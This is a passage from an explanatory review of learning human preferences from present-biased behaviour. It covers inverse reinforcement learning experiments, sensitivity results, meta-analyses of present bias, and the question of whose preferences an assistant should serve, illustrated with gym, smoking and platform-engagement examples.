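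For comparison, they trained the network to imitate only optimal or only softmax agents, and tried an exact planning algorithm that assumed nearly optimal choices. The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward earned by planning optimally for the rewards each method inferred.

| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes softmax | Network learns, known rewards | Network learns, no known rewards | Exact planner |
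|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the bias helps, but that the network's imprecise planning lowers the score by more than the learning raises it. This holds for the noiseless people in the first two rows. With noisy people the exact planner did far worse, but mainly because it didn't account for the noise correctly. It scored only 8.7% even for noisy people who had no other bias. The experiment doesn't include an exact planner that allows for the right amount of noise, which would be a fairer comparison for the learned rule.

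Time inconsistency alone lowered the score only slightly here. The network that assumed optimal behaviour scored 86.4% for noiseless naive people and 87.3% for noiseless optimal ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well enough when people eventually reach the best square, because the learner only has to find that square to earn nearly all the reward. People who gave in to temptation more often would be a harder test of that assumption.

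Methods that predicted behaviour well did not always infer the rewards well. Shah and colleagues also trained a network without known rewards and without first teaching it to imitate an optimal agent. It predicted 71% of naive people's moves when the walls of the grid changed, more than any other method, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. The exact planner predicted just 25% of the moves, but acting on its inferred rewards earned 96% of the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem, in which a sufficiently flexible rule can fit the behaviour with almost any rewards.

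### When a known bias helps

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) removed the neural network to measure how much a learner could gain from the correct model of the bias. The researchers simulated eight kinds of bias by changing one part of the standard planning calculation at a time. Their main experiment used 20 random environments, each with ten states and 64 possible reward functions, few enough for exact Bayesian inference.

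Assuming softmax choice with the standard planning calculation worked very badly for biased people. It could leave the learner with worse estimates than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to improve the estimates substantially. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, such as a low discount factor for someone who looked only a few steps ahead.

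With the correct model of a person's bias, many biased people were easier to learn from than rational ones. In one grid, a rational person detours around a hole to reach a distant reward worth 4, whether a nearby square is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearby square if it is worth 1, so only the short-sighted person's route reveals what that square is worth.

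Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulated driving with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, so the learner did no better than guessing. Watching drivers who planned three steps ahead gave the learner about as much information as ruling out two of the four.

The restaurant grid has this property too. If a patient person walks to the cafe, the learner can infer only that they value the cafe more than a donut. Alice's abandoned trip sets both a lower and an upper limit on the cafe's value to her, provided the learner knows her k.

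Chan and colleagues' "hyperbolic" people are impatient but not time-inconsistent. The planning formula values a reward R that is t steps away at R/(1 + tkR). The reciprocal of this value is 1/R + tk, so delaying two rewards equally adds the same amount to both reciprocals and never changes which reward is better. The study therefore supports modelling impatience and short-sightedness but doesn't test naive or sophisticated agents, which Shah and colleagues tested in an earlier experiment.

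### Worst cases and typical cases

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee nearly correct rewards. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any dataset and assumed model, a person who differs very slightly from the model but whose rewards the learner gets badly wrong. This person differs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

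They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the average KL divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's. The error therefore shrinks to zero as the model's probabilities approach the person's. One assumption is that the data determine the rewards uniquely, which the previous section showed is often false. Another, strong log-concavity, implies that an action can't become less likely and then more likely again as a reward increases.

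Sophisticated people can violate the second assumption. Suppose the only donut store is on Beth's short route, three steps from the start. The cafe is worth 10 and is five steps away by the short route or seven by the detour. With k = 1 and no noise, what Beth does depends on the value of a donut:

- Below 3.3, she takes the short route because she can walk past the store.
- Between 3.3 and 5, she takes the detour.
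- Above 5, she takes the short route again, this time for the donuts.

The guarantee therefore doesn't cover her, even if her choices are slightly noisy. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that simple navigation problems can violate the assumption. But small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the inferred rewards in their experiments with simulated biases and human data.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1. They prove that any error in δ, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5 for the usual models with exponential discounting. An error in α is harmless by comparison because it only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant.

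Potential shaping explains why a tiny error in δ can do so much damage. Suppose a learner uses δ = 0.89 when the true value is 0.9. It could add 890 units to the reward for buying a gym membership and subtract 1,000 from every reward at the gym. Its predictions would stay the same, since 890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0. With the true δ, these changes make buying 10 units worse, or 10,000 units worse if both are multiplied by a thousand.

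The theorem allows rewards of any size, so it describes what can go wrong when the learner has no other information about them. If the learner could rule out potentials above 100, shaping with the same error in δ would change an action's value by at most 1 unit per step. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards for this reason, but warn that the true reward must remain among them.

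They prove a similar result for small errors in observed behaviour. Someone who barely prefers exercising and someone who barely prefers going home will both exercise about half the time, so a slight measurement error can reverse the inferred preference. Their distance measure ignores the size of the stakes, so it rates this as a serious error even though the wrong advice would do the person very little harm.

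*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a learner that assumes the wrong δ isn't even guaranteed to find the best policy. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper left hyperbolic discounting as an open question. Their 2025 paper answered much of it with the theorems on agents with different discount functions, described in the previous section.

### Other causes of apparent present bias

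A learner can also choose the wrong kind of explanation. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes people who are perfectly patient but can't forecast the future accurately. They estimate how good a future event will be by imagining it, which gives them an unbiased but noisy signal, and combining that signal with their prior belief about events of that kind. The further away the event is, the noisier the signal and the more they rely on the prior.

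Suppose the prior has mean μ and the variance of the noise is proportional to the delay t. If an event is really worth u, the average forecast is

μ + (u − μ)/(1 + kt)

where k is the variance of the noise at one step divided by the variance of the prior. When μ is 0, this is the hyperbolic discount function multiplied by u, even though the person doesn't discount at all.

With μ = 0 and k = 1, the average forecasts in the gym example equal the naive hyperbolic discounter's values, so the forecaster also buys a membership and then goes home. But the forecaster has patient preferences. Buying and exercising is really worth 13 to them, and going home is a mistake by their own standard at every moment.

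The two explanations predict different responses to information. The patient forecaster would exercise after learning that the benefits were worth 30, since −16 + 30 is positive, but the naive discounter already knows their value and would still go home. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that people will appear more patient when they have experience with a decision or more time to think about it. They cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a similar task that resembled foraging.

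The forecasters reverse their preferences because they learn more as an event approaches, so they don't want to restrict their later, better-informed choices. This model can't explain why the gym members and payday borrowers described earlier would pay for incentives to change their own behaviour. Gabaix and Laibson expect forecasting errors to exist alongside true present bias.

Apparent patience also depends on the prior. If people expect rewards of a certain kind to be worth about 100, they will on average forecast that a reward of 110 one day away is worth 105, and wait for it instead of taking 100 now. A learner that estimated k from choices about one kind of reward could therefore be wrong about another kind, even if the person's values and the noise in their forecasts were the same for both.

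People may not calculate discounted values. In 2015, Ericson and colleagues found that simple heuristics predicted choices between earlier and later payments better than exponential or hyperbolic discounting did. The best heuristics weighed absolute and percentage differences in the amounts and delays. Such a rule can produce preference reversals, because a one-day difference is proportionally large between today and tomorrow but small between 30 and 31 days. A system shouldn't apply these weights as a discount rate to health or work, because they describe how someone compares two offers, not how much the person cares about their life a month from now.

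Someone who abandons a plan may also just have found out what they like. A person who buys a gym membership and soon stops going may have discovered that they hate the gym. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what a system can infer from people who are still learning in this way. They consider two kinds of learner:

- A no-regret learner's average loss, compared with always choosing optimally, shrinks towards zero. An observer can eventually tell which action is best for this person, but not how much worse the others are. Someone who likes thrillers slightly more than comedies and someone who hates comedies may both end up watching only thrillers.
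- A softmax learner keeps choosing worse options sometimes, at rates that settle down as the person's estimates improve. These rates reveal the differences in reward if the observer knows α.

For people like these, recent choices reveal more about values than early ones, but this isn't true of a naive discounter who never learns about their own bias. Each unused membership leaves that person at least 1 unit worse off than staying at home, so their average loss doesn't shrink and neither model describes them. Repeating the same mistake many times is therefore evidence against ordinary learning, though a short record may not contain enough repetitions.

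### How large β is

If present bias is the right explanation, the learner can use estimates from experiments to judge which values of β are plausible. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combines 86 studies and estimates an average β of 0.94 for money (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97), after correcting for selective reporting. For nonmonetary rewards, the estimate is 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86). Present bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for other rewards, such as things people consume.

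The difference matters if a learner takes its β from one kind of experiment and applies it to another kind of choice. In Ericson and Laibson's example, exercise lowers utility by 6 units now, so someone who naps instead must value the later health benefit at less than 6/β. That limit is about 6.4 if β is 0.94, the estimate for money, and 8 if β is 0.75. Using the estimate for money could therefore lead the learner to underestimate how much the person values their health.

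Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examine 220 estimates from 28 articles on experiments in which participants divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. They find present bias on average, but the estimates vary widely between studies. The type of reward is the main source of the variation, though it matters less once they correct for selective reporting. In studies with money, the estimates also depend on how long participants wait for the supposedly immediate payment.

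Experimenters often delay the earliest payment slightly, so that collecting it is no easier than collecting a later one. If present bias applies only to what a person gets right away, even a short delay may hide it. *How Soon is Now?* tests this on 494 people in Kenya, some of whom received same-day payments right after the session and others at the end of the business day.

Present bias may depend on certainty as well as timing. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, either two days in advance or just before starting. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of the choice was both certain and immediate. Experiments that carry out only one of each participant's decisions, chosen at random, could therefore underestimate present bias.

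Not every study finds a large gap in present bias between money and other rewards. In an experiment with 697 high-school students from low-income families in China, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food. The two biases were moderately correlated across students, and the measures of time preference predicted alcohol consumption and academic performance.

These averages are best used as a prior, because individuals and situations differ. The gym members in the earlier incentive experiment had an average β of 0.55, well below the meta-analytic estimate for nonmonetary rewards. Most of these studies infer β from choices, so forecasting errors like those Gabaix and Laibson describe could lower the estimates even if people had no true present bias.

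### A test on language models

Researchers can't check an inferred reward function against a person's true one, but they can tell a language model what to value. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this to test whether preferences and planning flaws can be estimated together. They wrote instructions for 24 characters with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment, or equally about their own and others' earnings. Three language models played these characters in three games of up to five rounds each, which involved contributing to shared goods or using shared resources.

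The method is close to Evans and colleagues' Bayesian inference. Its unknowns include how much the player cares about money, inequality and the environment, and how it divides its concern for money between itself and its partner. They also include a discount factor, a softmax parameter, the chance that the player looks only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat its last action, and the chance that it chooses at random. The researchers told each language model how its partner would behave, so they didn't have to infer the model's beliefs about the partner.

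The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the game, but the match was weaker in detail. The average estimated weight on money was 0.47 when the instructions set it to a third and 0.48 when they set it to a half. For a character meant to care only about the environment, the instructions implied a weight of 1, but the estimate was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. The instructions aren't a perfect standard, because the language model may have failed to follow them in the second game.

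Estimating the planning flaws together with the preferences also predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning. A model fitted to one game still helped predict behaviour in the others, which is some evidence that the inferred preferences were more than a summary of one set of choices. When given no character to play, the language models seemed to give their partner's earnings as much weight as their own in simple one-off choices, but almost none in the games.

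This is encouraging for joint estimation, but it is little evidence about present bias, because Abels and colleagues use exponential discounting and don't estimate foresight. When their simulated player plans ahead, it assumes that it will choose optimally in later rounds, even though it may then look only one step ahead or choose at random. The player is therefore naive about its own flaws by assumption. To test whether a learner can recover foresight, researchers would need players whose β and believed β they had set themselves.

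## Whose preferences the learner should serve

Suppose a learner has correctly inferred that the naive person in the gym example discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, and that the rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for enjoying the benefits. The person bought the membership intending to exercise, but now that they are at the gym they want to go home. An assistant with this information still can't tell whether to help them stay or leave. The model already includes both wishes, so more data would only make the estimates of them more precise.

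The designer therefore has to choose a standard. The main candidates are:

- Utility with the bias removed: the sum of the rewards, without any extra weight on the present.
- The first self's plan: whatever the person thought best at the start, using their own discounting.
- The present self's wish: whatever the person wants when the assistant acts.
- The sophisticated choice: what the person would do without help if they predicted their own behaviour correctly.
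- Agreement among all selves: a change is an improvement only if some self gains and none objects.
- System 2's reward: the planner's reward in models that give the planner and the doer separate ones, with or without the effort of self-control subtracted.

IRL papers mostly adopt one of these with little argument. Evans and colleagues equate a person's preferences with undiscounted utility. They hope people will delegate choices to systems that act on their preferences, but they don't explain why undiscounted utility should override what Alice wants when she reaches the donut store. Shah and colleagues scored their learners by how much reward an optimal planner would earn, which also takes a consistent planner's view. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* and Kleinberg and colleagues take system 2's preferences as the person's true ones.

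### What is left when the bias is gone

Setting β to 1 removes a quasi-hyperbolic discounter's bias and leaves δ in place. With δ = 0.95, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 15.2 + 27.1 = 10.9. A hyperbolic curve has only one parameter, k, and setting it to 0 removes all discounting. The plan is then worth 13, and a benefit 40 years away counts as much as one tomorrow. A designer who finds that too patient has to choose a δ, which the hyperbolic model doesn't supply.

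The choice of standpoint can change the advice. If the benefits were worth only 24, buying and exercising would still be worth 7 without discounting, but it would be worth less than staying at home for any δ below about 0.72. The first self would also prefer to stay at home, since the plan would be worth −1 − 16/2 + 24/3 = −1 to that self. The table shows how large the benefits must be for the plan to be worthwhile from different standpoints.

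| Standpoint | Benefits must exceed |
|---|---|
| No discounting | 17 |
| Ten steps before the purchase | 18.5 |
| One step before the purchase | 23.3 |
| At the purchase (the first self) | 27 |
| At the gym | 32 |

The earlier a hyperbolic discounter evaluates the plan, the closer their evaluation is to the undiscounted one. If the benefits are worth 24, then one step before the purchase the person wants to buy and exercise, but at the time of purchase they do not. "The first self's plan" therefore depends on when the assistant starts observing the person.

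This problem is much smaller with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the threshold is 17 at every point before the purchase, because β then multiplies every reward in the plan equally. It rises only to 18 at the purchase, when the fee is immediate, and then to 32 at the gym. Setting β to 1 therefore matches what the person wants whenever nothing in the plan is immediate, which may be one reason economists who use this model find the long-run view natural.

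Judging the plan by its undiscounted total reward also requires knowing the right rewards. Two sets of rewards can fit a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour equally well, even though the plan totals 13 under one and −2 under the other.

### What an assistant would do

With benefits of 30, the standards lead to different actions at each stage.

| Standard | At the purchase | At the gym |
|---|---|---|
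| Undiscounted utility | Encourage the purchase and arrange a commitment | Remove the option to leave, if possible |
| First self's plan | Offer a commitment | Hold the person to their plan |
| Present self's wish | Sell the membership | Let them leave |
| Sophisticated choice | Warn them that they won't go | Let them leave |
| Agreement among all selves | Discourage buying a membership that will go unused | No guidance |

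With benefits of 24, an assistant that maximises undiscounted utility would still push the person to exercise, against what they want both at the counter and at the gym.

An assistant that always does what the person currently wants leaves them with a membership they don't use, which is where a naive person ends up without help. Reminding them of the benefits wouldn't help, because they already know what the benefits are worth. A reminder helps only people who have forgotten or misjudged the benefits, like the patient forecasters in the previous section.

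A commitment would work, and a sophisticated person would accept one. A naive person sees no reason to, so the assistant would first have to convince them that they will go home without one.

Warnings alone can help or harm. In the earlier example of someone who must miss one of four films to write a report, a naive person misses the film worth 13 and a sophisticated person misses the one worth 5, so a convincing warning saves 8 units. But with a ticket for just one of the films, a naive person sees the film worth 8 and a sophisticated person sees the one worth 3. If the assistant has no commitment to offer, a convincing warning then leaves a naive person 5 units worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a related result, that a small present bias can severely harm only naive people when costs are immediate and only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

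Few options can be ranked if all of a person's selves must agree. Going home at once is better than buying a gym membership and not using it, because the first self saves the fee and no later self minds. But the self at the gym objects to exercising, so exercising and staying at home can't be ranked. This standard also assumes that each self cares only about the present and the future, which an observer can't confirm from choices because nobody can choose their past.

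A designer could compromise by adding up the selves' valuations. Compared with staying at home, buying and exercising is worth 1 to the first self and −1 to the second, so with equal weights the two values cancel. The result depends on whether the designer includes a third self, who has nothing to decide and enjoys 30 units.

With two systems, the right action for the assistant can depend on whether the effort of self-control counts. Suppose that, by system 2's standard, the dieter values kale at 1 and a donut at −1, and that resisting the donut takes effort worth −3. Left alone, they eat the donut. If effort counts, nagging them into choosing the kale while the donut is in front of them leaves them at 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than the donut's −1. Hiding the donut leaves them at 1, because they eat the kale without effort. If effort doesn't count, nagging and hiding are equally good.

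### The case for the planner

O'Donoghue and Rabin have long argued for judging a person's welfare by their long-run utility, which means setting β to 1. In their 1999 paper they imagine a time before the person has any decision to make, when no period is the present and none gets extra weight. They argue that present bias mostly affects everyday choices, where one self wants to give in and nearly all the others would rather it didn't.

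Ericson and Laibson's choice between exercise and a nap shows how lopsided this can be. As before, today's session is worth −2 to the person and each later session is worth +1. Suppose they must choose between exercising every day for 30 days and napping every day. On the first day, the exercise programme is therefore worth −2 + 29 = 27. It stays worthwhile until day 27, and only on the last two days would the person rather nap. (On the first day they would like best to nap once and start tomorrow, which is worth 29.)

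A standard that requires every self to agree couldn't recommend the programme, because of those last two days. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider that standard too strict. By 2015 they had found that the two standards often lead to the same conclusions, and they conjectured that economists would eventually accept long-run utility as the best single criterion. They also advise checking whether a conclusion still holds under a different criterion.

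Regret seems to support the planner too. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host concludes that the guest wants more and keeps refilling the bowl, but the guest goes home wishing they had eaten less, as the planner would have preferred. But regret is a poor standard by itself, because the person feels it after the pleasure or effort is over. Someone enjoying the benefits of exercise would be glad to have exercised even if it had taken 1,000 units of effort at the time.

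People's willingness to restrict their own choices is stronger evidence, because they give something up. Ericson and Laibson describe Schilbach's field study of rickshaw drivers in India, a group that drinks heavily. About a third of the drivers in the study gave up roughly 10% of their daily income for a week so that some of their pay would depend on passing an alcohol test.

This is unusual, though. In most experiments people won't pay anything for a commitment, and few commitments sell well outside the laboratory. Ericson and Laibson suggest several reasons:

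- People may be naive about their present bias.
- Commitments can be costly to provide, as personal trainers are.
- Strict commitments work badly when circumstances are uncertain.
- Deadlines at work and pension plans may already do the job.
- People may control themselves through self-imposed punishments instead.

Some choices that look like commitments may instead reflect naive forecasts. Someone who buys a small tub of ice cream, even though a large one is better value, may be protecting themselves from temptation or may just expect not to want any tomorrow.

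Using commitments to settle the dispute is also circular. A person always chooses a commitment in advance, when the planner's view prevails, so treating that choice as authoritative assumes that the planner's view is the right one.

Ericson and Laibson consider whether laws could provide independent evidence. Voters support compulsory schooling and retirement schemes that limit people's freedom to spend now. But people are better at predicting other people's present bias than their own, so voters may support these laws to restrain others. Ericson and Laibson leave open how much weight these laws deserve as evidence.

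### The case against

The β, δ formula does not show that β is the mistake. Critics of the long-run view point out that the same formula would describe people who are happiest living in the moment but overthink when they plan ahead. For them, the plan would be the error, and the assistant should let them leave the gym. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" to "present-biased" because calling the behavior a bias assumes that it is a mistake. Some critics also suspect that the long-run view appeals to economists because they are successful, hard-working people who project their own values onto others.

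Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a standard that never overrules choice. Roughly, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. In the gym example, the person would choose to exercise when making the purchase but would choose to go home once at the gym, so neither option counts as better.

Larger differences can still produce a ranking. The person would choose exercising at either time if it came with an immediate bonus of more than 1 unit, and going home at either time if that came with a bonus of more than 4 units. Exercising is therefore worth between −1 and 4 units more than going home, measured at the gym. The undiscounted figure of 14 is far outside this range, and the person's valuation would approach it only if they chose a very long time in advance.

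The standard becomes less useful as the horizon lengthens, because a present-biased person given repeated chances to take a reward early could accept less and less. With β = 0.95, δ = 1 and one-day steps, a reward in 30 days must be more than 4.4 times as large as a reward tomorrow to count as better. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the standard may be informative about short-term procrastination but not about saving for retirement.

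They therefore allow an analyst to exclude some choices. In later work, Bernheim argues that the analyst should exclude only mistakes, which are choices made by someone who misunderstands their options or the consequences. By this test, the naive person's purchase is a mistake because they falsely believed they would use the membership, but going home from the gym is not, because they know what they are giving up. The assistant should therefore correct the person's forecast when they are buying the membership, and let them leave the gym.

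Addiction may be different. In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel argued that drug-related cues make an addict's brain overestimate the reward to come. If that is true of the smoker, their choices during a craving are based on a false forecast, and an assistant could give more weight to what they wanted the evening before. This argument relies on evidence specific to addiction, so it doesn't extend to present-biased choices in general, such as skipping the gym.

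A defender of the planner can reply that a standard which gives no answer is of little use to an assistant that must either offer the cigarette or not. Leaving the decision to the person in the moment favours the doer in practice. Ericson and Laibson also cite Beshears and colleagues, who argue that people's actual interests can differ from the preferences their choices reveal and propose several ways to identify those interests.

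The long-run view counts the doer's pleasure at the same weight as everything else, and removes only the extra weight that the person puts on pleasure because it is immediate. This is the reply to another objection, that the doer's pleasure is real. The torn smoker gets 6 units of enjoyment from a cigarette and suffers 8 units of harm, so smoking is worse than abstaining on the long-run view. If the enjoyment were 9 units, smoking would be better.

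The effort that self-control takes is a harder problem. It is a reason to remove temptations, such as the donut, instead of urging people to resist them, but removing an option also changes the experience of choosing. Some people are proud of picking kale when a donut is available, and an assistant that hides the donut takes away that pride. Asking them whether they want it hidden doesn't fully solve the problem, because that decision can also bring pride or guilt.

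Serving the planner can also conflict with honesty. Suppose someone at the gym wrongly thinks the benefits are worth 34. They value exercising at −16 + 34/2 = 1, so they exercise. If an assistant tells them the true figure is 30, they go home and lose 14 units by the undiscounted standard. One answer is to correct the belief and offer a commitment at the same time, so that the person can follow their plan without being deceived.

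A designer who accepts the long-run view can still misjudge whom it applies to. O'Donoghue and Rabin think differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from tastes, prices and early peer pressure than from differences in present bias. An assistant that hid cigarettes from every smoker would therefore frustrate many who are content to smoke, without serving their long-run preferences.

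### Platforms that learn from engagement

Online platforms already face this choice on a large scale. Many users regret the time they spend on them, and a common explanation is that platforms profit from keeping people online. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a more basic cause is that platforms infer what users want from what users do. A host who refills the chips because guests keep eating them can make the same mistake without any commercial motive.

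Platforms could learn more about what users value from when they return to the site than from whether they watch another video. Impulse easily sways the choice to keep watching, but returning days later depends more on whether earlier visits were worthwhile. If the pull of a tempting video fades quickly and the effect of a valuable one lasts, a learner can use the timing of return visits to separate the two. Researchers have shown that this works on synthetic data generated under that assumption. Real users may also return out of habit, which would look like lasting value.

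Competition could help even if users are naive. Ericson and Laibson describe Laibson's proposal that naive people can choose employers and other institutions by their reputation for leaving people satisfied, without wanting or noticing any paternalism. People might choose digital assistants the same way, which would favour assistants that serve the planner, provided that satisfaction is easy to observe and users can switch.

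### Assistants with a duty to the user

Law offers another approach. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or trustee, has a legal duty of loyalty and care to the person who relies on them. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain that these duties apply when an expert has power over someone and no contract could specify everything the expert should do. Many AI systems meet both conditions. Few users read the terms they agree to, and a system trained to maximise clicks can learn to present choices in ways that get people's consent without informing them. The European Union's Data Governance Act already requires some companies that manage personal data for others to act in those people's best interests.

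Under Benthall and Shekman's procedure, designers should establish the context and whom the system serves, assess those people's best interests, and combine the interests if there are several people. The system must then be loyal to those interests and meet the standards of care for its field.

Loyalty would rule out some behaviour, such as a gym's app selling someone a membership because it predicted that they would pay and never come. But it doesn't determine whether the app should help a member stay and exercise or go home, because the same client wants both. That depends on how the designer assesses the client's best interests.

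Trustees' duties suggest two ways to do this. Trustees who invest other people's money must follow the prudent investor rule, which relies on an expert standard instead of each beneficiary's wishes. A health assistant could similarly follow medical advice on exercise, but it would then serve a general view of what is good for people. Trustees with several beneficiaries also have a duty of impartiality. They may give some beneficiaries' interests more weight than others', but not out of favouritism or self-interest. If the law treated a person's successive selves like beneficiaries, an assistant could favour the first self, but not because the assistant's owner profited from it.

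### Asking people which of their motives they endorse

A different approach is to count a motive as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that an AI system start from the preferences a person's behaviour reveals and then subtract the influences the person would rather not have, which could include prejudice, worry or immediate temptation.

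This would distinguish the torn smoker from the contented one, even though they smoke equally often. The assistant would help the torn smoker quit because they reject the craving, and would leave the contented smoker alone because they don't object to it. The gym-goer could likewise say whether they see going home as weakness or as a sensible change of mind.

Preferences about preferences can conflict as well. Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants to stop procrastinating, but not if stopping makes them less imaginative. The proposal gives priority to the higher-level preference, so the wish to stay imaginative limits how far the assistant should fight procrastination.

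The main risk is that the assistant's questions influence the answers. Armstrong suggests inferring preferences from data the assistant can't affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year, and staying close to the preferences they feel most strongly about. This doesn't fully remove the original problem, because people may also endorse different things at different times. A smoker might one evening call the craving a weakness and the next morning defend it as one of life's pleasures. The designer would then have to decide which statement to follow.

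### When helping changes the data

*Recommendation and Temptation*, described earlier, used simulated users with fixed preferences to test a recommender that favours lasting value. Tests on live platforms show a further difficulty, because any intervention there changes what users do, and the recommender then learns from their new behaviour.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which this happened. A platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The recommendation algorithm learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds. This made the platform more engaging, and the effect continued after the campaign ended. The paper recommends judging such interventions by their long-term effects on the whole system, because changes like this may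 not show up in the immediate results. It also suggests that platforms could design interventions to learn about preferences that users' ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal.

The same thing could happen to an assistant that helps someone keep to a plan. Suppose the gym-goer accepts a commitment with an immediate penalty of 2 units for leaving without exercising. Exercising is still worth −1, but leaving is now worth −2, so at α = 1 they exercise 73% of the time instead of 27%. A learner that ignored the penalty would estimate the effort of exercising at 14 units instead of 16. It might then treat the commitment as unnecessary and remove it, and the gym-goer would go back to skipping the gym.
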